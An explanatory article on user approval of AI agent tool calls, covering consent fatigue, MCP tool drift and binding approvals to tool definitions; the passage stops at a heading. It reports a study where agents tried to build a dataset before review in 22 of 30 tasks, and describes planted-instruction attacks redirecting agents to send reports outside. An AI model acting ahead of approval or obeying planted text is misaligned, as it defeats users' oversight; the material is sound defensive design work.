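# User approval of automated actions: why one-time consent protects weakly, and how to design and test an approval step

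## What an approval prompt is meant to do

An approval prompt is a dialog that stops an automated action until a person allows or refuses it. Phones show one when a new app first tries to use the camera. AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, now often show one before deleting a file, sending a message or running a command. The prompt is meant to let the user stop an action before it causes harm that may be hard to undo. Most products then reuse the answer. A user who has clicked "always allow" will not see the prompt again, even if the software behind it has since changed. Much of the weakness of approval as a safeguard comes from this reuse.

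### How an agent acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model only produces text. The program, called the host application, treats some of that text as requests to use a tool, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces its next request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, counting a system as an agent only if it could choose its own tools, change things outside the conversation and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. When someone types "send the weekly figures to the team", the agent therefore picks the operations that follow, and the user may first learn of them from an approval prompt.

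Some tools, such as those for editing a file or running a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes), come with the host application. Others come from tool servers, programs that offer tools to an agent, usually through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool server publishes a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each tool. The schema is a machine-readable list of the fields a call may contain and the type of value each takes. The specification's example is a weather tool called `get_weather`, with a single field for a city name or zip code. The model uses the name, description and schema to determine whether the tool suits the task and what to put in the fields.

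This material doesn't show what the server's code does with a call. Developers write the names and descriptions themselves, and no central authority checks that they fully describe a tool's effects, as Yan points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). MCP also lets a server change its list of tools over time and notify host applications that have subscribed to such notices.

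The running example adapts a scenario from *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026). A tool server offers `send_report`, which sends a report to a team address. The schema in the first release accepts a field for the report's text and rejects all others, so the agent cannot specify another recipient.

### Where the prompt sits and what it offers

In MCP the host application handles the user's decisions and enforces consent, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lays down; the tool server does neither. A typical call goes through these steps:

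1. The host application fetches the list of tools and passes it to the model.
2. The model selects a tool and fills in its fields. This is only a proposal, and nothing has happened yet.
3. The host application compares the proposal with the rules it has stored.
4. If no rule settles the matter, the host application shows the approval prompt.
5. After a "yes", the call goes to the server and the server executes it. After a "no", the refusal goes back to the model, which may look for another way to finish the task.

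*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking actions against stored rules in a fixed order: first the rules that forbid, then the rules that permit. Whatever remains goes to a person.

The developer of the host application decides whether an approval prompt appears at all. Under the MCP specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call, and the user should see the inputs before the call is sent. In standards language, "should" is a recommendation, weaker than "must", and the specification doesn't prescribe a form for the interaction. One product may therefore ask about every call while another connected to the same tool server asks about none. A product's default can also change. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files, as Anthropic's *How we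 built Claude Code auto mode* describes. Since August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started by default with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Products label their buttons differently but offer much the same choices. "Once" covers the single call on the screen. "For this session" covers similar calls until the session ends. "Always" creates a standing approval, which the software reuses for later actions without asking again, and "never" creates a standing refusal. *SkillGuard* (2026), a proposed permission system, offers "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Deny", and its session approval keeps any limits on resources in the original rule. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission,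 as Michael and Roesner found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents.

Standing approvals are common. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts.

Suppose the user of `send_report` does the same. At the first prompt, the user checks where the report is going, sees the team address and sensibly clicks "always allow". Some months later, a new release adds an optional field that accepts any destination, but the stored rule still reads "allow `send_report`". Every call that worked before still works, so the user has no reason to check again.

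### When an approval protects

An approval protects the user only while they judge the request well, the action that runs is the one they judged, and their "yes" still reflects their judgement when others benefit from getting it.

Users need both information and attention to judge a request well. Without enough information, even an attentive user can misjudge one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Attention drops with consent fatigue, when users face so many requests that they agree without weighing them. It also drops with miscalibrated trust, since users who overestimate the agent's reliability have little reason to check a request for faults. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno,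 Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that turns ten quick approvals into a permanent rule may be basing that rule on fatigue.

Even careful judgement is of little use if the action that runs differs from the one the user judged. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) observes that any confirmation assumes the dialog describes the action faithfully. That assumption can fail even when no one lies. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command programmers use to delete old build files and recompile. In one workspace it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history, because a file in that workspace defines what "clean" means.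 A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart. A mismatch can also arise later through drift, which is any change, innocent or hostile, in the object of approval (the exact thing a "yes" is taken to cover) after the user approved it.

Other parties have reasons to want a "yes". A tool's developer wants people to use a new feature, a product team may count completed tasks, an attacker needs one careless click, and an agent cannot finish its task while a prompt is open. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value as a measure once people or systems are pushed to raise it. Pressure to collect approvals can likewise produce more clicks without more judgement. Anthropic's engineers addressed a version of this risk when they built the automated reviewer for Claude Code. They removed the agent's own prose from the reviewer's input so that the agent could not persuade it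 to make a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. A person who reads an agent's explanation of its own request does not have this protection.

A single failure is enough to make an approval ineffective. The user of `send_report` was attentive and nobody pressured them, but the approval stopped providing protection on the day the tool changed.

### How much harm the prompts stop

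Two quantities determine what approval prompts achieve. The ask rate is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt at all. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown in a prompt that the person refuses. Multiplying them gives the result:

**share of harmful actions stopped = ask rate × catch rate**

The share of harmful actions that approval prompts stop is the ask rate multiplied by the catch rate. If an agent proposes *N* harmful actions, *A* of them trigger a prompt and the user refuses *R* of those, then *R*/*N* = (*A*/*N*) × (*R*/*A*), where *A*/*N* is the ask rate and *R*/*A* is the catch rate. If the ask rate is 40% and the catch rate is 14%, then out of 1,000 harmful actions, 600 run without a prompt. The other 400 reach the user, who refuses 56 and approves 344, so the prompts stop 5.6% of the harmful actions.

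The 40% is only an illustration. The 14% is rounded from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers refused. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated reviewer, so the figure should not be treated as a fixed rate for people in general. Using it with an ask rate from another source also assumes that the harmful actions that trigger prompts are about as easy to recognise as those in the test.

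Yan's experiment provides both factors in a single setting. People without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Another group decided on each action as it came up.

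| Case | Ask rate | Catch rate | Stopped by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked illustration | 40% | 14% | 5.6% |
| Yan, users' own rules | 81% (199 of 245) | 33% (66 of 199) | 27% (66 of 245) |
| Yan, every action asked | 100% (238 of 238) | 60% (142 of 238) | 60% (142 of 238) |
| Tool changed under a standing approval, perfectly attentive user | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The formula counts only the actions that prompts stop. In the group with rules, "never" settings blocked another 31 overreach actions without a prompt, and the 27% does not include them. The formula also treats every harmful action as equally bad and every refusal as final, even though the agent may achieve the same result another way.

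Because the ask rate and the catch rate multiply, a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. At an ask rate of 40%, a user who never makes a mistake still stops only 40% of the harm. At a catch rate of 14%, asking about every action stops only 14% of it.

A standing approval is the extreme case. Suppose the agent that uses `send_report` reads a message containing a planted instruction to forward reports to an outside address. The agent fills in the new destination field, and the host application finds the stored "always allow" and sends the report without a prompt. The ask rate is zero for every harmful action that the new field makes possible, so the approval step stops none of them, even with a catch rate of 100%. In the staged test by Ameur and colleagues, a client that simply accepted tool updates let the report out in this way. Their agent followed a script and always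 obeyed the planted instruction, so the test shows that the approval step did not stop the report, but not how often a real model would obey. The same failure can happen without an attacker if a developer adds the field as a convenience and an agent guesses wrong about who should receive the report.

Asking more often raises the ask rate but lowers the catch rate. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Outside Anthropic, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents and found that they approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience. With Anthropic's two catch rates and invented ask rates, a design that prompts for 40% of harmful actions and keeps its users fresh stops 6.8% of them, while one that prompts for all of them and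 wears its users out stops 5%. Extra prompts help only if they raise the ask rate by a larger factor than they lower the catch rate. In this example, the ask rate rises by a factor of 2.5 and the catch rate falls by a factor of 3.4.

The trade-off is only a tendency. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they refused a smaller share of the overreaching actions they were asked to approve. The comparison is imperfect because eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to build up, and the rules determined which prompts each person saw. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reducing prompts is enough to restore attention.

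A better design is possible because the ask rate counts only harmful actions, while fatigue builds up over all prompts, including harmless ones. If users of `send_report` were asked before every weekly report, they would learn to click through. Asking only when the destination field appears would interrupt them once, when there is something new to judge. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks again when a tool's inputs widen, though they could not determine how two of them behave.

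## Stating what was approved and how it can change

Designing an approval step starts with writing down what the user is approving. The rule that the software stores may differ from the text on the screen from the first click, but designers can easily overlook this because the prompt seems to state what is being approved. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a prompt for the command `npm test`, which runs a software project's tests. The button for a standing approval reads "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so a user who was shown one command also approves that command with anything added after it. Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file and applies it in all later sessions in that project.

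Even the plain command `npm test` has no fixed meaning. Like `make clean`, it runs whatever a project file defines, in this case `package.json`, and the agent may edit that file during its ordinary work.

### From a single command to a whole task

Seven things can change after a user gives approval: the tool's code, its description, its input fields, the remote endpoint (the network address that receives the calls), the owner, the data that a command reads, and the model driving the agent. How many can change without a new approval prompt depends on how broadly the approval defines what it covers.

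| Object of approval | What the approval fixes | What can change without a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command with arguments | The text of the command | The program behind the command, the files and data it reads, the model |
| Tool version | The version number | The arguments, the libraries the tool uses, any remote service it calls, the data, the model |
| Tool name | The name | The code, description, input fields, endpoint, owner, arguments, data, model |
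| Publisher or server | The publisher's or server's name | The set of tools, including later additions, and everything about each tool |
| Whole task | The user's description of the task | The choice of tools, their order and arguments, and everything about each tool |

Even when a user approves one exact command, its effects can change. In Claude Code, a rule without an asterisk matches only one command. Anthropic's documentation suggests such a rule for `find build -type f -delete`, which deletes every file in a folder called `build`. If a colleague later saves something valuable in that folder, the old approval covers its deletion.

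A fixed version number does not guarantee that a tool's code or behavior will stay the same. The Model Context Protocol registry does not let developers change a version's number or other metadata after publishing it. But the registry entry only points to a package or a web address, and most packages use other packages, which an installer may fetch in newer releases. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that servers fixed at one version silently pulled in new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeated the same calls to 59 tools at fixed versions for eleven weeks, and seven began to respond differently.

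A standing approval that names only a tool covers every value of every field the tool accepts, now or later. In Claude Code, for example, the rule for a tool from a tool server consists of the server's label and the tool's name, as in `mcp__puppeteer__puppeteer_navigate`. Its settings files do not accept a rule that restricts such a tool to particular field values. Ameur and colleagues counted 1,197 changes to tools' inputs in 604 releases. In one of these changes, a command-running tool in the server Desktop Commander gained a field for choosing the shell.

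Approving a whole server also approves tools that don't exist yet. The rule `mcp__puppeteer__*` covers every tool that the server named "puppeteer" offers, including any that its developer adds later. The name doesn't establish who runs the server, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns that different servers may report the same name. The server's address may also pass to someone else. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX reviewed 15,465 listed MCP servers and found expired domains. Another party may be able to register an expired domain and receive the calls.

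The widest approval covers whatever the agent does to complete a task. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator working for Anthropic, tested 72 scenarios containing text planted to make an agent do harm. With permission prompts and automated review switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is not neutral, because the models ran in different host applications and Anthropic commissioned the test, but it suggests that changing the model can greatly alter the risk of an approval even when every tool stays the same.

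Updates to the host application can also change what a stored rule covers. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a rule blocking the agent's web-fetching tool also stopped the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages that users publish through Claude. Since that version, the same line in the settings file no longer stops the agent from reading them.

### What the public registry records

The best evidence on how often tool servers change comes from MCP's public registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish a server under a name. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages to install and remote endpoints with those of the next version.

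Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed what they advertised. Kraishan classed a change as silent when the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one such change. More important for approvals, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved a remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their registry name. MCP has no mechanism for notifying installed clients of such a move.

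| Kind of change | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Remote endpoint added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 6.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 4.2% |

For the 40.6% figure, Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, whether it corrected a typing error or stated a new purpose. Only about four of those percentage points come from servers that had some other silent change but no rewritten description. The percentages also leave out servers that had published only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry.

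Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a careful review of a new server could be out of date within a day.

The census doesn't cover tool definitions, which matter most to someone approving a tool. None of its 72,606 version records contains one, because the registry's format has no place for them. A client uses the registry entry to find the server, then sends the running server a `tools/list` request to get the tools' names, descriptions and input fields. The specification also lets a server offer different tools to users with different access rights, so there may be no single list that a registry could store. A developer could add a destination field to `send_report` without changing the registry description. If the tool ran on a remote server, the developer could do so without publishing a new registry version.

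Studies of the tools themselves find many changes. In the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. Designers therefore cannot use registry data to determine how often approved tools change, and Kraishan notes that the census understates instability because of this gap.

### How quickly a checked entry goes out of date

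Designers need to know how long a particular check remains good, as well as that many servers change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry over the 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026, during which the registry grew from 3,510 entries to 18,966. The snapshots cover 19,099 servers. For each server in each snapshot, Bharti computed two hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when the text changes. One covered the entire registry entry and the other covered only the description, which the registry limits to 100 characters.

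Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed and 3.3% had a new description. After 89 days the shares were 19.1% and 6.9%, although these later figures are based on the first weeks, when the registry was small. Among servers with at least ten intervals between observations, 75.2% never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

This unevenness makes a common shortcut misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every server had the same chance of changing each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

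**1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%**

This is three times the share that Bharti measured, because many of the daily changes came from the same few servers. A designer who used the shortcut would greatly overestimate how many users would face a changed server in a month. But the few users of a very active server would see many more changes than the average.

In Bharti's test, re-checking only the servers that had changed most in the past would have missed most of those that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days and selected the top 5%. This selection included 26–29% of the already listed servers whose entries later changed, but only 19–22% of those whose descriptions did. When servers that joined the registry after the ranking are also counted, the selection included only about 10% of the servers with a new description.

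The ranking missed so many servers partly because only 5.0% had changed their description even once in the 44-day period, and the history of description changes could not distinguish among the other 95%. Roughly half of the servers that changed later were new arrivals, which had no history to rank. New arrivals also changed most often. Among servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A host application that looks more closely only at servers with a record of change would therefore overlook many of the servers a user has just installed.

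Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the hash of its registry entry changes, and regularly sweeping the full registry to cover the rest. Bharti runs a commercial scanner of MCP servers, but has published the data and code behind the main results. A more serious limitation for approvals is that the hashes cover only registry text. A server's tools can change while its entry stays the same, so the 75.2% that never changed may not be safe to leave unchecked.

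### Approvals that are too wide from the start

Drift is a problem only if the approval specified something definite, and many approvals don't. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permits any Python script. Such a rule restricts only the name of the interpreter, the program that runs the code. The code itself can be anything, including a script the agent wrote seconds earlier. Anthropic considers such rules practically the same as allowing every command.

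The 5% and 43% in the announcement could be shares of all active users or only of those with a hand-made rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that is practically unlimited. In the second, about 24% of active users (48% of 49.5%) wrote such a rule.

Independent evidence comes from UpGuard (2026), a security company that collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public code repositories. It found that 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any script for Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript) and 2.6% allowed any command in the Bash shell. At most 31.5% of the files therefore allowed at least one of the three. This lower total does not refute Anthropic's figures, because UpGuard counted files rather than users and published its results in January, months before Anthropic's count. The sample may also be atypical, since developers normally keep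 these files out of public repositories. Both sources still show that thousands of people have approved actions whose content nobody had specified.

People write broad rules because a rule that matches only one exact command is little help when the next command differs by a file name. But it is hard to choose which part of the command to leave open. `git log *` allows only the subcommand that displays a project's history, with any options. `git *` looks almost the same but allows every git command, including those that publish code or discard work. UpGuard found that 22.2% of the files allowed the deletion command `rm` with any arguments, and only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding something.

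Claude Code partly remedies this by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Other designers could do the same, but this doesn't limit the rules that users write themselves. In auto mode, where an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, Claude Code suspends the broadest of those rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

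### Why hostile drift is hard to notice

Most of the changes in these studies are probably maintenance, such as fixing faults, adding features and moving to new hosting companies. Kraishan considers most of the 370 host moves routine migrations. A scan of the source code of 14,353 servers found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, but the scan looked for known patterns and would miss well-disguised ones.

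Maintenance with no malicious intent can still change what an approved call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server, which agents use to manage code on that site. Both accept a `create_repository` call that gives only the new repository's name, but version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. Similarly, when a call didn't mention public network access, one preview release of Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud service left it on and the next switched it off. Both updates made the default safer. But an operator who returns to an older version after a fault also brings back the public default, and an approval of the tool's name covers both versions.

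A hostile change can arrive in the same form. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how an attacker published a malicious Claude Code extension on the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider reach it. According to *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026), version 2.1.314 later replaced the malicious release. An approval of the extension's name would have covered that release too, and another update would not have seemed unusual for a product whose version numbers run past 2.1.300.

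Takeovers are even harder to detect if they are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of Kraishan's 370 host moves was a takeover. A reviewer who investigated every move would also examine 369 harmless ones. The registry also lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server disappeared from the registry and came back, 12 of them with a different description, but could not determine whether any of those names had changed hands because the data contain no record of ownership.

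Frequent change is at best a weak warning sign. In Kraishan's scan, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan attributes both to careless development, and the study cannot show that one causes the other. In a sample that Kraishan checked by hand, only 56% of the scanner's findings were real. A host application could use this signal to decide which servers to examine first, but not to identify an attack.

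Comparing what a tool could do before and after a change is therefore a better basis for approval than guessing why the developer made the change.

### An inventory for `send_report`

The user meant to approve only this: this server's `send_report` tool may send the text of a report to the team address and nowhere else. If the user had configured the server under the label `reports`, Claude Code would store only `mcp__reports__send_report`. The inventory below compares that stored line with what the user knew at the time.

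| Part of the request | What the user saw | What the system stored | What may now differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_report` from the server "reports" | Both names | The tool behind the same names |
| Description | "Sends a report to the team" | Nothing | The stated purpose |
| Input fields | One field, for the report's text | Nothing | A second field, for any destination |
| Content | That week's figures | Nothing | Any text the agent puts in the field |
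| Code | Nothing | Nothing | The release and the libraries it uses |
| Endpoint and owner | Nothing | Nothing in the rule | The host that receives the report and whoever runs it |
| Model | Nothing in the prompt | Nothing | The model that fills in the fields |
| Recipients | The team address | Nothing | The people who receive mail sent to that address |

The two stored names still match after the update. The host application had the description and input fields when it showed the prompt, so it could have saved a copy. But the recipients can change even when the tool, the server and the call stay as the user approved them. If an administrator adds an outside contractor to the team's mailing list, for example, the report will go to the contractor too.

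## Tying the approval to the thing approved

If the host application had saved the description and input fields of `send_report` with the approval, it could have detected the new destination field before the changed tool sent its first report. This kind of check, called binding, confirms that what runs is what the user approved.

### How binding works

Most forms of binding use a digest, which is another name for a hash like those that Bharti computed for registry entries. The better methods make it infeasible to construct another text with the same digest. A host application can bind an approval in five steps:

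1. Before showing the prompt, it collects whatever defines the object of approval, such as the server's identity and the tool's name, description and input schema. It writes these in a fixed order, so that a mere reshuffling doesn't look like a change.
2. After a "yes", it computes a digest of this material and stores it with the approval.
3. Before each later call, it computes the digest again from the tool's current definition.
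4. If the two digests match, the call goes ahead.
5. If they differ, the host application suspends the approval, holds the call and shows the user what changed. A new "yes" replaces the stored digest, and a "no" keeps the tool blocked.

The host application needs the full text as well as the digest, because two digests reveal only that something changed.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the comparison in a test of QuantHarness, a system in which AI agents write and test trading strategies. A reviewing model approves the finished code, the system records digests of the approved files, and a later step freezes the code as the final version. The researchers ran 30 tasks and altered the code between approval and freezing in 14 of them. The system froze none of the altered versions with the digest check on and all 14 with it off. The 16 unaltered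 versions went through in both conditions.

The change was only an added comment, which does not affect how a program runs. The test therefore shows that a digest catches any change to the approved files, even a trivial one that hardly needs a new review.

Approval also has to come before the action. In another test, Mao and colleagues gave agents a reason to build a dataset before the reviewer had approved its design, and the agents tried to in 22 of 30 tasks. A check at the moment of the call blocked all 22 attempts, all of which created files when there was no check.

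A digest detects changes only in the data it is computed from. The scanner mcp-scan formerly computed its digest from a tool's description alone, and it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues changed only the input fields. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a fingerprint that covers both the description and the schema. For servers that run on the user's computer, Ameur and colleagues add a digest of the command that starts the server, and a change in that command suspends all of the server's tools. Remote servers need an equivalent check, such as one on the address that receives the calls, because hundreds of servers in the public registry have moved to another host under the same name.

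A server can also change a tool just after the host application has compared the digests. The prototype by Ameur and colleagues therefore checks every outgoing call against the schema that the user approved. If the approved `send_report` had no destination field, the prototype blocks any call that contains one before it leaves the user's machine, even if the server now accepts that field.

### Deciding which changes need a new approval

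The strictest rule, pinning, requires a new approval after any change to the definition. It is simple and catches every change to what the digest covers, but it interrupts the user even when a developer corrects a spelling mistake.

Under a compatibility rule, the host application asks for approval again only if a change breaks calls that used to work. Developers already use this standard to decide whether an update is safe to install, but it is a poor one for approvals because an update can keep every old call working and still allow dangerous new ones.

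SchemaCaps, the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, requires a new approval when the change widens what the agent can do with the tool, as far as the input schema shows. Let [S] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] the set that the new schema accepts. An update is compatible if

**[S] ⊆ [S′]**

which means that the new schema still accepts every old call. SchemaCaps looks at the values that each field can take. If V(S) is the set of possible values of a field under the old schema and V(S′) the set under the new one, the old approval carries over only if

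**V(S′) ⊆ V(S)** for every field that matters.

The two conditions run in opposite directions. Compatibility requires that nothing disappears, and SchemaCaps requires that nothing new appears.

In this comparison, SchemaCaps gives an omitted field the default that the schema declares, or the value "absent" if there is none. The first release of `send_report` rejected unknown fields, so the only possible value of `destination` was "absent". The new release also allows any text. Every old call still works, so a compatibility rule would allow the update. Under SchemaCaps, the host application suspends the tool and asks the user for approval because the set of possible values has grown.

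The command tool in Desktop Commander changed in the same way. In version 0.1.34, `execute_command` accepted only `command` and `timeout_ms`. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. If a user had allowed only certain commands with one shell in mind, another shell may interpret the same text differently, so the restriction no longer determines what will run. SchemaCaps suspends the tool because `shell` previously had to be absent and can now be any text. The user can then approve the new version, refuse it or narrow the approval, for example to calls that omit `shell`.

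Ameur and colleagues call a field authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how an action runs. A new field that can't change any of these, such as a page number for search results, is harmless. By default SchemaCaps treats every field as authority-bearing, but the host application can keep its own list of exceptions. The server can't influence this list, so a developer can't avoid a prompt by giving a dangerous field a harmless-sounding name.

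Guessing from field names which fields are authority-bearing works badly. A version of the rule that guessed this way missed a deployment tool whose `env` field began to accept more values. By the researchers' own judgement, a quarter of the fields it flagged were not authority-bearing, and it found at most 60% of the fields that were.

| Change to an approved tool | Pinning | Compatibility | SchemaCaps |
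|---|---|---|---|
| Optional destination field added | Prompt | No prompt | Prompt |
| Existing field accepts more values | Prompt | No prompt | Prompt |
| Harmless `priority` field added | Prompt | No prompt | Prompt, unless the host application lists the field as harmless |
| Optional field becomes required | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| Description reworded | Prompt, if the digest covers it | No prompt | No prompt |
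| Tool behaves differently, definition unchanged | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |

A developer could also try to widen a tool in two updates. The first makes the schema accept undeclared fields, and the second declares one of them as a destination. The second update looks harmless because the schema already accepted any extra field. SchemaCaps treats the first update as a widening and prompts the user for approval then.

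Asking for approval only when the new schema accepts a call that the old one refused would miss changes to default values. If the declared default of a `visibility` field changes from "private" to "public", the schema accepts exactly the same calls, but a call that leaves the field out now publishes something. SchemaCaps compares the values that take effect, so it detects this change. It can't detect a default that exists only in the server's code.

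The rule is harder to implement correctly than a digest. No program can decide for every pair of schemas whether one contains the other, so SchemaCaps prompts the user when its checker can't decide. It also prompts the user when a schema ties fields together, for instance by requiring either an ID or a path, because checking each field alone could miss a widening. An earlier version still accepted 27 of 330 widening changes without prompting in a computer-generated test. Ameur and colleagues corrected it, and the new version missed none of the 330 and none of 333 in a second set. However, it still prompted the user about 123 of 270 harmless changes in the first set. The researchers have proved the underlying logic mathematically but have only tested the checker.

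### What each rule costs on real servers

Ameur and colleagues measured the number of prompts using the same 604 releases in which they had counted 1,197 changes to tools' inputs. The releases belong to 39 MCP server packages and date from January 2025 to September 2026. Of the changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one field.

| Rule | New approvals needed | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
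|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 0 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps, every field treated as authority-bearing | 645 | 0 |

A compatibility rule and SchemaCaps require almost the same number of approvals, but for different updates. The compatibility rule prompts the user when an update breaks old calls, and 323 of those updates let the agent do nothing new. SchemaCaps accepts these 323 without a prompt and instead prompts the user when an update widens what the agent can do. It uses 28 more prompts than the compatibility rule and catches all 412 of the widening updates that the rule misses.

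Most of the 412 were probably unimportant, since the count treats every field as authority-bearing. When the researchers judged which fields do carry authority, they found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened one. One such field, in the server for the web-scraping service Firecrawl, sets a web address that receives data. Another, in a GitLab server, sets the target project. The paper's own authors made these judgments, although two of them labelled the cases separately and a third settled their disagreements.

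These changes were also concentrated in a few servers. The name-based method flagged 84 compatible changes, and two packages accounted for 62 of them. None came from the official reference servers. The pilot shows that ordinary updates widen tools in ways that matter, but designers can't use it to estimate how often this will happen to a typical user.

The releases also added 907 new tools, which need approval under all the rules. This brings the total to 1,552 approvals for SchemaCaps and 2,911 for pinning the whole definition. Ameur and colleagues warn that even SchemaCaps's 645 prompts for existing tools could lead people to approve without looking, and they haven't tested how many of those prompts users would consider unnecessary.

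The two forms of pinning differ by 807 approvals, all for changes to titles and descriptions alone. SchemaCaps avoids these prompts by ignoring such changes. This is its main weakness, because the model reads the description and a hostile developer can put instructions there without changing the schema. A sensible compromise is to apply SchemaCaps to the input schema and pin the description separately, with an automated check of each rewording before interrupting the user.

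### Precedents in payments, browsers and package managers

European payment law has required binding for years. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets technical standards for authenticating customers, requires that the payer see the amount and payee of an online payment, and that the authentication code be valid only for that amount and payee. This is called dynamic linking. A customer who confirms €40 to a bookshop has not authorised €400, or €40 to anyone else, but the code does not cover other details, such as which books the shop sends. Binding two fields works because most of what can go wrong with a payment involves the amount or the payee. Few agent tools have two fields that so obviously cover most of the risk.

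Web browsers apply a widening rule, disabling an extension when an update adds a permission (Ameur et al.). An update that stays within the old permissions goes through, even if the extension now uses them for something else. For example, an extension that can already read every page can start sending those pages elsewhere without needing new permission to read them.

Package managers, the programs that install software libraries, pin packages with a lock file. It records the exact version of every package in a project, including the packages that other packages need, usually with a digest. If only the main package is pinned, the packages it needs can still change. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three of the seven tools that changed their responses did so after being reinstalled at the same version. Their software development kit accepted a range of versions of one library, and the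 installer had picked a different version. A lock file that covered the library would have prevented this.

DataStax's *MCP trust* applies the same idea to tool definitions. A scan requests the current definitions from a list of trusted servers, compares them with a file called `toolprint.lock` and fails if they differ. After an intended change, a developer updates the file and commits it to the project. The scan also runs weekly, so it can detect a change in an outside server even when nobody has edited the project. But a weekly scan can leave a changed tool in use for days. For a tool that sends data or spends money, the host application should compare the definitions before each call.

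### Signed mandates for purchases by agents

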